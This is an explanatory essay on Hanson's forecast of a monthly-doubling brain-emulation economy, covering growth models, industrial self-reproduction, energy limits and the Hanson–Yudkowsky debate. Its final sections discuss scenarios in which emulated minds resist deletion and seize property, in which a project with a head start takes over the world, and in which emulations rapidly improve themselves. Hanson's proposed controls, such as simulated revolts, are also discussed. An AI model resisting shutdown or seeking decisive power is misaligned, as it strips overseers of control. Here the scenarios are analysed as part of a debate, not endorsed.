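Restrepo points out that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The falling wages in Hanson's model fit this exception. Doubling labour, capital and computers in his model less than doubles output, which is what happens when something else, such as land, is in fixed supply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* likewise predicts that land and energy will hold wages down in the long run. An economy that grew several thousandfold in a year would run short of both much sooner than a slow-growing one, so Restrepo's wage floor is least dependable in Hanson's forecast.

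### Why a thousand people would do most of the work

Today the best worker can fill only one job, so other employers have to hire someone else. Emulations can be copied, so the best one can fill every vacancy. If two emulations cost the same to run and one does a job 10 per cent better, employers have little reason to use the other.

A firm can also train several emulations and copy only the one that learned most. With enough copies, the training cost per worker is tiny, even if the training took decades of subjective time. Originals who start early can also build up experience in many kinds of job before others arrive.

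In the 2012 talk, Hanson imagined employers choosing only a few hundred of the world's seven billion people to copy, whereas the book describes a thousand leading clans. Emulations would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They would also share their original's weaknesses, so one person's bad habit of judgement could appear in billions of workers.

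### Later work on explosive growth

Later growth models mostly support Hanson's basic mechanism. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments about AI that can replace human workers and give three reasons to expect explosive growth. They define this as output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles in about two years and eight months.

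A larger economy can pay for more research. New ideas get harder to find, but if AI can do the research, extra output can also pay for more researchers. Growth then keeps accelerating if the exponents of all the inputs that investment can expand add up to more than 0.68. This threshold comes from an estimate of how quickly American research has run into diminishing returns. In Hanson's main example, the total is 0.77 once machine workers arrive, so adding this kind of research would make growth accelerate instead of staying at 45 per cent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the low threshold depends on new knowledge fully making up for diminishing returns in production.

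Erdil and Besiroglu also find that explosive growth is possible without any improvement in technology. Using 2023 hardware prices and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, they put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. If the economy reinvested a fifth of its output, it could build such workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, a worker costs $150,000 and even reinvesting all output would barely be enough. In the same model, monthly doubling with a fifth of output reinvested would require workers that cost little more than $100 each. These costs include computing but not robot bodies.

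Their remaining argument is about a one-off jump in output. If machines take over 90 per cent of tasks at almost no cost, and everyone then works on the other 10 per cent, output could rise a hundredfold, which over ten years would be growth of 58 per cent a year. But a hundredfold rise is fewer than seven doublings, so an economy doubling every month would complete it within seven months.

They also examined nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and slow automation, and judged each one unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. Their conclusion supports Hanson's claim that growth could speed up at least tenfold, but it is little evidence about monthly doubling, which is growth of more than 400,000 per cent a year.

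### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists expect a much smaller effect because some tasks are hard to automate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to these "weak links". If every task is essential, doing some of them extremely well makes the others more valuable, and the slowest tasks limit how fast the economy can grow.

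How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Hanson's production function has a σ of one. With σ at one or above, an unlimited amount of one input can make output unlimited, even if everything else stays the same. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

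(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, which is roughly half of all paid work, would raise output by less than a fifth.

Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger numbers from nearly the same formula, partly because they use a higher σ and partly because they let people move from automated work to the remaining tasks. The table shows how much output rises under each assumption when machines take over 90 per cent of tasks in an economy where all tasks are equally important.

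| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers do not move | 2.7-fold | 10-fold |
| Workers move to the remaining tasks | 27-fold | 100-fold |

Moving workers between occupations makes a tenfold difference here. A software engineer would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the lower row is a better guide to the eventual gain than to the first few years.

The long-run effect of weak links is more serious for Hanson's forecast. In his model, leaving a few jobs to humans lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do the last 5 per cent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

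Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If automation continues at its past pace in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 provided machines can eventually do everything. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

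The speed of automation also matters in other recent models. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI research. If the set of tasks that only humans can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually limit the pace of research. AI systems also have to become cheaper to run, because this increases the number of automated researchers, as population growth does for human ones.

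Brain emulation avoids much of the weak-links problem. AI software may learn to write programs years before it can manage a classroom, but an emulation of a kindergarten teacher would have the teacher's patience and judgement from the start. With one good emulation of a worker from each major occupation, machines could take over the mental part of nearly all work at about the same time. This is a strong reply to Jones and Tonetti, whose forecast is slow because weak links disappear gradually.

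Emulations would still need bodies for physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour remains a bottleneck however much computing power there is. Hanson assumes that well-engineered robot bodies would let emulations do everything people can.

Some customers might also insist on human service. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work. Live entertainment is probably supplementary, since an economy could keep doubling its factories and computers without any more human musicians.

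Whether checking the machines' work is a weak link depends on who does it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth is limited by the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation. If people insisted on approving important decisions themselves, growth could be no faster than their checking allowed. If they let emulations do the checking, the economy could grow much faster, but people would have to rely on copied workers to find other copied workers' mistakes. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links can make accidents and attacks worse even while they slow growth, because damage to one essential part of the economy can badly harm the rest.

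## How fast factories can reproduce themselves

Emulations would end the shortage of workers, but an economy that doubles every month must also double its power stations, steel mills, chip plants and buildings every month. Hanson also bases the monthly figure on how quickly today's factories could reproduce themselves if they never ran short of labour. His estimate is about right for some individual industries, but at least four times too fast for a whole economy that uses only production methods already tried somewhere.

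### Hanson's figures

Hanson's book, as quoted in Bryan Caplan's Econlib review (2016), gives the example of a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in about three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other components took equally long to make, or in five weeks if they took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that present manufacturing technology can reproduce itself in "a few weeks to a few months". Extrapolating from past growth, he gets a doubling time for the economy of a week to a month, and he uses one month for the rest of the book.

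The printer is the RepRap, an open-source design. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, counted about 2,500 of them after a year and a half. If all descended from a single machine, their number doubled about every seven weeks, which fits Hanson's range. But the printers made only the easiest of their own parts, and people bought the motors and electronics from ordinary suppliers and assembled the machines by hand.

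Hanson makes the general claim in a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. Factories, he writes, usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. If machines could replace nearly all workers, the economy would follow what economists call an AK model:

Y = A × K

In the equation Y = AK, Y is output, K is capital and A is the output that each unit of capital yields in a year. There are no diminishing returns, so an economy that reinvests all its output grows at a rate of A minus the rate at which capital wears out. It can double in a month only if A is large enough when measured across all its capital, not just the printers.

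### Why the whole economy is slower than its factories

The maximum self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if all its output went into making more of its own machines. It can be much lower than the rate for any single industry.

An economy might have two industries of equal size, one making machines and the other making power stations. To add capacity for one more unit a month, each industry needs one unit of its own product and four units of the other's. If power stations were free, the machine industry could reproduce its capital in one month, and so could the power industry if machines were free. Since neither is free, each industry has to supply both itself and the other. Adding a unit of capacity to both takes five units of each product, which one existing unit of capacity in each industry would need five months to make. The whole economy therefore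 takes five times as long to reproduce its capital as either industry seems to when studied alone.

Doubling takes less time than payback because new equipment starts adding to production before the whole stock has been replaced. With continuous growth, the doubling time is about 0.69 times the payback time, or three and a half months here.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a blog post proposing a machine shop able to copy itself, states that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy. Any smaller system depends on supplies from outside.

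### What the American economy's accounts imply

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, calculates the maximum self-reproduction rate from real data. It uses American government tables for 2017 that show what each of 398 industries buys from all the others. To these it adds official figures on each industry's buildings and equipment, how fast they wear out and how many hours they run. On the fastest growth path all industries grow at the same rate, g, and their output has three uses:

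x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is a list of every industry's output, and A, D and B are tables of what each industry needs per unit of output. A·x is the materials and services used up in production, D·x is the equipment that replaces what has worn out, and g·B·x is the new equipment needed for growth. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the value of g at which these three uses take up all output, leaving nothing for households.

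This calculation assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, and it includes the cost of building them. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also gives payback times for individual industries, assuming that plants run around the clock and don't need offices or other capital that only human workers use. The table shows these times in days, for today's energy supply and for an economy that runs on electricity from present-day solar farms.

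| | Today's energy supply | Electricity from solar farms |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 | 10 |
| Iron and steel | 18 | 19 |
| Machine shops | 19 | 19 |
| Machine-tool makers | 29 | 29 |
| Electric power | 30 | 572 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 | 4 |
| Whole economy | about 320 | about 760 |

Hanson's one-month doubling time is close to the figures in the rows for machine shops and machine-tool makers, but each of these rows counts only the industry's own product. Machine-tool makers need 29 days to produce all the machine tools needed to double their industry, including those their suppliers use up. That figure leaves out the concrete, steel, wiring and power also needed for the expansion. When every industry has to provide for all the others, payback takes more than ten months and doubling takes about seven months.

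The right-hand column shows how one slow industry can hold back the rest. A present-day solar farm needs more than a year and a half to produce the electricity that goes into building another one. An economy that depends on such farms can't grow faster than they do, however quickly its machine shops work, so it takes about 17 months to double. With today's energy supply, the doubling time is seven months. Free energy would cut that only to five and a half, because steel and machinery would then become the limit.

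### How sturdy the calculation is

The series starts with the most favourable assumptions and adds costs one at a time. These are the resulting doubling times in months, first with all plants staffed around the clock but stopping for maintenance, then with no stops. They account for the offices and other human-related capital that the previous table leaves out.

| Cost added | Normal stops | No stops |
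|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Robots and computers do the work | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Mining and energy get more expensive | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| People consume part of the output | 26.0 | 14.6 |

The price of automated labour has little effect on the doubling time, which depends mostly on the steel, machinery and buildings that the workers use. The second row assumes a $30,000 robot body and a middling estimate of the computing power that matches a human brain. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time with normal stops rises only to a year and a half.

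The growth in the last row is probably too slow for an emulation economy, because emulations' consumption would mostly be their own running costs, and the model already counts most of these as labour costs. Spending by human owners would still slow growth, though competition would favour owners who reinvested more.

The model makes growth look considerably faster by assuming that industries are already in the best proportions for it. To reach those proportions, machinery would have to rise from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The series estimates that this shift would take several years with present methods. That is most of the five years Hanson allows for the whole changeover, and it would only get the economy to a doubling time of about a year.

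The industry categories are also broad. An average for all electronics could hide a severe shortage of the machines that make advanced chips, and emulations would need many chips. But the calculation assumes today's technology, while an emulation economy would have billions of engineers looking for faster ways to build things. The series treats its result as a cautious lower bound for an economy whose technology is improving quickly.

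### Waiting for new equipment

Delays cost more as growth speeds up. While a factory is under construction, the steel and machines inside it produce nothing, and the rest of the economy keeps growing. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows this with a one-industry model. If r is the growth rate without delays and L is the time before new capital starts working, the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−g × L)

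For an economy that would double every month if new capital worked immediately, the formula gives these results:

| Delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 month |
| 1 month | 1.6 months |
| 3 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 year | 5.1 months |

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is close to the fastest anyone has built a large plant. Since materials arrive gradually during construction, the series counts the average delay as about half the building time, or nearly three months for this factory. An economy that doubles every month grows eightfold in three months, so with a delay that long, each unit of capital would have to produce eight times as much as it would with no delay.

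Emulations could shorten the planning, and robot crews could work at night. But concrete still has to set, furnaces have to reach working temperature and ships have to cross oceans.

### Faster methods

Today's factories suit a world with expensive workers and low interest rates. Other designs make more sense when labour is nearly free and capital can double within a year. For example, a cheap machine that wears out quickly is a better investment than one that lasts 30 years, because an economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in that time, and the long-lived machine is a negligible part of it for nearly all of its useful life.

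Some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each ton of steel. The maximum rate at which the American economy could reproduce itself has fallen by more than half since then, because manufacturers kept replacing workers with equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months by combining the best methods from five different years and assuming short-lived equipment, better management and no offices. It concludes that past or present methods can't make doubling much faster than that.

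Monthly doubling would therefore need new technology, at least for the slowest industries. The energy supply looks able to grow faster than the solar row in the earlier table suggests. The series describes a solar panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers spread on fields, lasts only one year and uses very little material. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to replace itself. The energy supply could double about every 16 days, after allowing for the factories that make the system and the time they take to build.

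Nobody makes such panels on a large scale. The design depends on perovskite cells, a type of solar cell still at an early stage, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Even so, the calculation removes the most obvious physical reason to think the monthly doubling in Hanson's forecast is impossible. It does not settle whether robots, vehicles and computer chips could also double monthly, since their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse.

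Making the equipment smaller might shorten the doubling time. The engineer behind the self-copying machine shop first estimated that it would take about a year to double, much like the whole economy. In a comment under the series, he says that most industrial processes run five times faster when the equipment is five times smaller. Together with continuous operation and shorter-lived machines, this cut his estimate to about five weeks. Each product would be 125 times lighter, so the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way.

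Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group itself calls rough, reaches similar conclusions with two simpler estimates. Manufacturing equipment and buildings in the United States are worth about twice the value the sector adds in a year, which suggests they could reproduce themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. The other estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that works day and night and earns back its price in five months. Having to build new factories, not just rent space in existing ones, raises this to one or two years, and cheap mental labour lowers it to about a year.

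Forethought expects the doubling time to shorten as manufacturers gain experience. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots would be doubling monthly after about five and a half years and twelve doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, this would take about two years.

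Forethought uses biology to estimate the eventual limit on how fast machines could reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it considers doubling times of days or weeks possible for advanced machines. Animals prove that complicated objects can copy themselves this quickly, but they grow from food that is already rich in energy, and they don't produce steel, electricity or computer chips. They are therefore better evidence that physics allows monthly doubling than that an industrial economy could achieve it.

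### How fast robot production is growing

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so this pace may not last. Production of four-legged robots, which are already used for inspection and security, was doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, an older product, was doubling about every eight years.

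Denain and Rivière also looked at sudden jumps in demand. During the Second World War, American production of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold a year and tank production 4.47-fold. Both doubled about every five and a half months. These were single products with government backing, and the rest of the economy supplied what they needed. Even with this support, output took more than five times as long to double as Hanson expects for the whole economy.

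Gearboxes would be the tightest constraint on humanoid production. Each robot in the report's design needs six planetary gearboxes and four of another precision type, and the world currently makes enough of each type for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand soared at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

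The report assumes that humans run the expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots that build robots. It is therefore weak evidence about the peak growth rate of an emulation economy, but better evidence about the growth leading up to it. If emulations arrived before robot bodies were plentiful, a shortage of physical labor might hold back billions of capable minds for the first few years, unless human workers supplied that labor.

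### Caplan's bottlenecks

In his review, Caplan calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim" and argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way. Zoning rules alone could prevent it, and even the most welcoming governments have plenty of other regulations, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. Natural resources and good locations would run short, and if emulations were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. Caplan would be amazed if emulations even doubled the economy's present growth rate. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he agrees that an emulation economy would grow "much faster", but takes this to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

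Hanson replied in his blog post *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument to show that farming or industry would never speed up growth, yet both did. Obstacles probably delayed those transitions, but people eventually overcame them. Regulation may also delay the emulation economy, and his book is about what happens after it starts. He adds that the incentive to remove obstacles would be enormous, since a city or nation that did so might quickly dominate the world.

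Caplan replied at Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because larger and faster changes run into more obstacles. He gave it a chance of no more than one in a million if emulations arrived, and predicted that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree. He thought Hanson was mechanically applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. Hanson's later summary, *Caplan Debate Status*, points out that Caplan seems to accept what the growth models predict but still expects bottlenecks to prevent it.

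The past transitions support Hanson in that growth sped up more than fiftyfold despite entrenched laws and habits, but societies had generations to change them while the economy doubled once in a lifetime or less often. In an economy that doubles monthly, new obstacles appear with every doubling. Firms could apply for building permits in advance, but to cover the next year's growth they would have to seek approval for an economy thousands of times the size of the current one. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cannot settle this part of the dispute, because it assumes in its faster scenarios that regulation takes no time.

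It does test the claim about resources. Over the first several doublings, lower-grade ores would make mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc two to three times as capital-intensive, but this would barely affect growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. At Hanson's pace, the economy would reach that size in two months. Once it was ten times as large, copper miners would be approaching ores so poor that extraction becomes drastically harder, though aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. With monthly doubling, the economy would grow tenfold in about a hundred days, so the reassuring estimates for metals cover only the beginning of Hanson's era.

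Caplan went further at Econlib, writing that the economy will never double even in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the comments. He asked what Caplan knew that Eric Drexler did not about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines and materials atom by atom. Drexler is the field's leading theorist. Yudkowsky also asked which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year, however much technology advanced.

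Yudkowsky has the better case on annual doubling. The input-output calculation gets close to it with ordinary machinery, provided robots can do all the work and owners reinvest nearly everything. Caplan could still be right if laws or unautomated jobs prevented this, but "never" is too strong. Nanotechnology is weaker support for monthly doubling because nobody has built a nanotechnological factory. If such factories existed and worked close to their solar panels, *The AI Industrial Explosion* can't rule out an energy supply that doubles in several days, based on energy requirements alone. Doubling would still take weeks if they stored power overnight and sent it across the country. A probability of one in a million looks far too low, because there is already a physical design on paper for an energy supply that could double in weeks.

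### The limit set by sunlight

Even if factories could copy themselves every month, they would soon run out of energy on Earth. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. The second number is about 9,700 times the first, and

log₂(174,000 / 18) ≈ 13.2

so if each unit of output keeps using the same amount of energy, 13 doublings bring world energy use close to all the sunlight that reaches the planet. At one doubling a month, this takes 13 months.

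The practical limit comes sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that efficient solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which the economy would need after just over eight doublings.

| Months of monthly doubling | Energy use, in terawatts | Compared with sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,600 | 3 per cent |
| 12 | 74,000 | 42 per cent |
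| 13 | 147,000 | 85 per cent |
| 16 | 1.2 million | 7 times as much |
| 24 | 300 million | 1,700 times as much |

Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat. After ten doublings, energy from sources other than sunlight would add about 15 per cent to the heat the Earth absorbs from the sun. This would warm the planet by about 9°C, according to a simple calculation that ignores changes in clouds and ice.

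Output can grow without using more energy if each unit needs less of it. To stay within the supply from solar panels on all land, the economy would have to use about 12 times less energy per unit of output after one year of monthly doubling, and about 50,000 times less after two. Computing, which would make up much of an emulation economy, may be able to cut its energy use per unit by a very large factor. Metal production can save little, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

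The alternative is to collect sunlight in space. A reader of Hanson's blog estimated that industry doubling monthly could surround the sun with very thin solar cells in about two years. Under the same assumptions, surrounding it at the Earth's distance would take a little over two and a half years. But equipment sent to Mars with present rockets would travel for around seven months, during which the economy on Earth would grow more than a hundredfold. Investors would have little reason to send anything so far until that growth had slowed.

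This limit falls within Hanson's estimate of seven to 16 doublings for the whole era. Earth could support seven doublings with today's energy use per unit of output. A full year of monthly doublings would need large gains in efficiency, and two years would need either extraordinary gains or an economy mostly off the planet.

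## Whether one project could take over

When an economy doubles every month, a project that starts six months early can be 64 times as large as its nearest rival. Hanson nevertheless expects many cities, firms and clans to grow together, with none dominating the rest. He defended this view in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and many of the comments. Hanson's main opponent on brain emulation was Carl Shulman, a guest contributor who later wrote about emulations as a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's research institute.

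### Why Hanson expects many winners

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to make tools that help it make better tools, and to keep them to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed something similar in 1962. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

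Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools, such as the computer mouse, couldn't design better tools. People still did most of the work, so each improvement led to less than one further improvement on average, and the process died out. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the average number of new fissions each fission causes can determine whether the reaction fades or keeps growing. Emulations could do the work of the engineers who improve emulations, so they are much better candidates for runaway improvement than Engelbart's tools were.

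Hanson's next reason is that producers depend on each other. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he argues that futurists tend to imagine space colonies, factories and AI projects as far more self-sufficient than they would be. A project that buys chips, electricity and machinery has to share its gains with its suppliers and wait for them to expand. The American input-output figures support him because they show how much each industry's growth depends on the others.

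Knowledge also spreads to competitors. Hanson thinks humans gained such a large lead over other primates mainly because chimpanzees couldn't copy the innovations in human brains. Farmers and industrialists could copy their neighbours, so the pioneers' leads were much smaller. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) finds that early adopters seem to have gained less over everyone else with each new growth mode. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

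Better sharing of information and wider trade explain part of the trend. Hanson also suggests that successful groups in recent transitions had fewer generations in which to displace others. Assuming 25-year generations, foragers went through about 10,000 generations each time their economy doubled, farmers about 36, and people today less than one. Emulations would reverse this decline, because they can copy themselves many times in a month. Hanson acknowledges that this part of his argument is sensitive to generation times, and he relies more on leaks and trade.

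Leaks might also become less common. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that outsiders can study a plough or a steam engine, but not software that stays on its owner's server. Emulations could also stay on their owner's server and work over a network.

### Decentralized but very unequal

The world in Hanson's book has many competitors, but some are enormous. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays, so most of them gather in a few dense city-states. Besides the thousand leading clans, there are firms larger than today's, with bigger market shares. Hanson guesses that no single clan, firm, city or nation would hold more than about a third of its respective total. A nation with a third of the world economy would still have a larger share than the United States has now.

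Politics could also become more concentrated. A ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of themselves. Shifting coalitions of clans might dominate firms and cities. Hanson expects big cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones.

Hanson's book also weakens his argument about trade. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a two-day delivery as taking five and a half years, so he expects very local production. Cities that make most of their own goods would depend less on one another, so one could more easily grow alone. They would still benefit from exchanging designs and software, which travel almost instantly, but a city could stop sharing those without having to close any factories.

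### What a head start is worth

Suppose two cities discover the same way to grow, with doubling time T, and one starts earlier by a time L. Once both are growing, the leader is larger by a factor of

2^(L / T)

The table shows how much larger the leader is for different head starts.

| Head start | Doubling every 15 years | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.01 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
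| One week | 0.09 per cent | 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| One month | 0.4 per cent | 26 per cent | 2 times as large |
| Six months | 2.3 per cent | 4 times as large | 64 times as large |
| One year | 4.7 per cent | 16 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

In an economy that doubles monthly, a one-day lead is worth as much as a six-month lead today. Hanson's trend can therefore continue only if head starts shrink about as fast as the doubling time. Some would shrink that much, because emulated engineers running at 1,000 times human speed could spend more than a subjective year studying a rival's product in half a day. But a follower that also needed a new chip plant or a government permit would still be months behind.

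The timing of the lead also matters. If a project is a year ahead while the economy is still growing at today's pace, its lead amounts to about 5 per cent. If it is still a year ahead when the economy is doubling every month, it could be thousands of times larger than its follower.

A project with a six-month lead could be 64 times larger than the next project and still be smaller than the rest of the world economy. If everyone else barely grows during those six months, the leader must start with about 1.5 per cent of the world economy, roughly the share of South Korea or Australia, to match all of them by the end. A company that starts with 0.1 per cent would reach only about 6 per cent of the world economy's original size. Economic growth alone could therefore make a six-month lead decisive for a country, but probably not for a company.

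Once the follower starts growing at the same rate, the leader's percentage lead stays constant. Keeping that lead small takes some combination of shared technology, trade and outside investment. If new methods reach rivals within a week, the leader stays only 17 per cent ahead. If the leader spends a fixed share of its output on outside supplies, its suppliers' sales double every month too. If anyone can buy shares in the leading project, its growth makes people all over the world richer.

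The economist James Miller, another guest in the debate, argued that capital markets would also help a rival with a worse design. If lenders expected the rival to make a profit eventually, it could borrow what it needed, so the leader's higher earnings would give the leader no financial advantage. Shulman answered that this works only if lenders trust the courts to make borrowers repay, and that a project that had grown more powerful than its government could ignore the courts.

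Even where courts work, money doesn't always flow to the best investment. Yudkowsky gave the example of Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, which grew mostly by reinvesting its own profits, although outsiders could have given it hundreds of billions of dollars once its record was clear. He summed up the importance of time in a comment: "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." If investors took six weeks to agree on a deal, a project that doubled monthly would be 2.6 times as large by the time they signed.

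### The 2008 exchange over emulations

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson describes how the race to build the first emulation might go. Once a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. Eventually one produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he didn't expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead.

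The leader would then have to make its emulation cheaper, mostly through many small savings, while news of its success drew investment to its rivals. It would start selling emulations once they cost less than workers in some profession. Selling them might expose its secrets, but Hanson thought it wouldn't be able to resist the revenue. The leader might earn trillions of dollars, and its country might become as dominant as Britain once was, but he didn't see how either could take over the world.

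Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* concentrates on the moment when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. From then on, the project can copy its own engineers and needs only computers to run them on. Shulman writes s for the researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations, h for the project's hardware and e for the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

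ds/dt = h × e

where e rises as s grows. Each improvement frees up computing power for more researchers, who look for the next improvement.

How fast emulations become more efficient depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose 5,000 engineers spend ten years on the first emulation, and a government then provides enough computers to run ten million emulations at human speed. In less than two days, these emulations would do as much research as the original team did in ten years. If every doubling of total research also doubled efficiency, ten doublings would take about 18 days and make emulations about 1,000 times as efficient. If every doubling raised efficiency by only 10 per cent, ten doublings would take about 2.4 years and make emulations only 2.6 times as efficient. Hanson expected large efficiency gains to be easy at first and then much harder, so the leader would progress quickly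 and then slow down.

Shulman thought a government would seize the technology and supply the hardware. If a company somehow kept its independence, it could sell music, books and games online without revealing who made them, or ask a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for server time.

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that profits from selling emulations wouldn't make a company better at inventing cheaper ones, and that anyone else with money could pay for research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson answered that the true cost of using an emulation in-house is the rent someone else would have paid for it.

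Hanson is right if there is an open market for emulations. Before the first sale, however, the leader has a workforce that its rivals can't hire. Shulman argued that keeping the emulations off the market would even be profitable, because selling them would expose the design and destroy the monopoly. The advantage lasts only as long as the project can keep its secret and its backers will wait for revenue.

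Shulman followed up with *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, in which a Google server farm runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and Google plans to replace them with copies of Bob. The Alices might resist, with help from other clans that expect the same fate. Shulman argued that if owners can reliably make whole clans accept deletion, someone could use the same control to build an obedient population and conquer the world. If they can't, the emulations are likely to take the owners' property.

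Hanson replied that people in many poor societies accepted early death and extreme inequality, though few of those societies were totalitarian. He suggested retiring emulations to cheap, slow virtual worlds, replacing obsolete copies gradually, and testing workers in simulated revolts. Copies of the same mind could also own the hardware and decide when to switch it off. Measures like these might be enough to run a business without producing an army, so the two options in Shulman's dilemma may not be the only ones. But simulated revolts would be just as useful for choosing loyal soldiers.

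Shulman also asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use these methods to take control of the world. Hanson didn't give a number and said Shulman first needed a convincing model of how a world dictatorship arises.

Yudkowsky considered an even shorter lead in *Total Nano Domination*. He imagined that molecular nanotechnology already worked, so computers were extremely powerful and nobody needed outside suppliers. One team gets working emulations a day before its rivals and runs them at 10,000 times human speed. The emulations experience more than a year in the first hour and use it to make themselves ten times faster. In the second hour they experience another eleven years. Yudkowsky didn't expect this exact future, and he agreed that the lead would give no special advantage if the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed.

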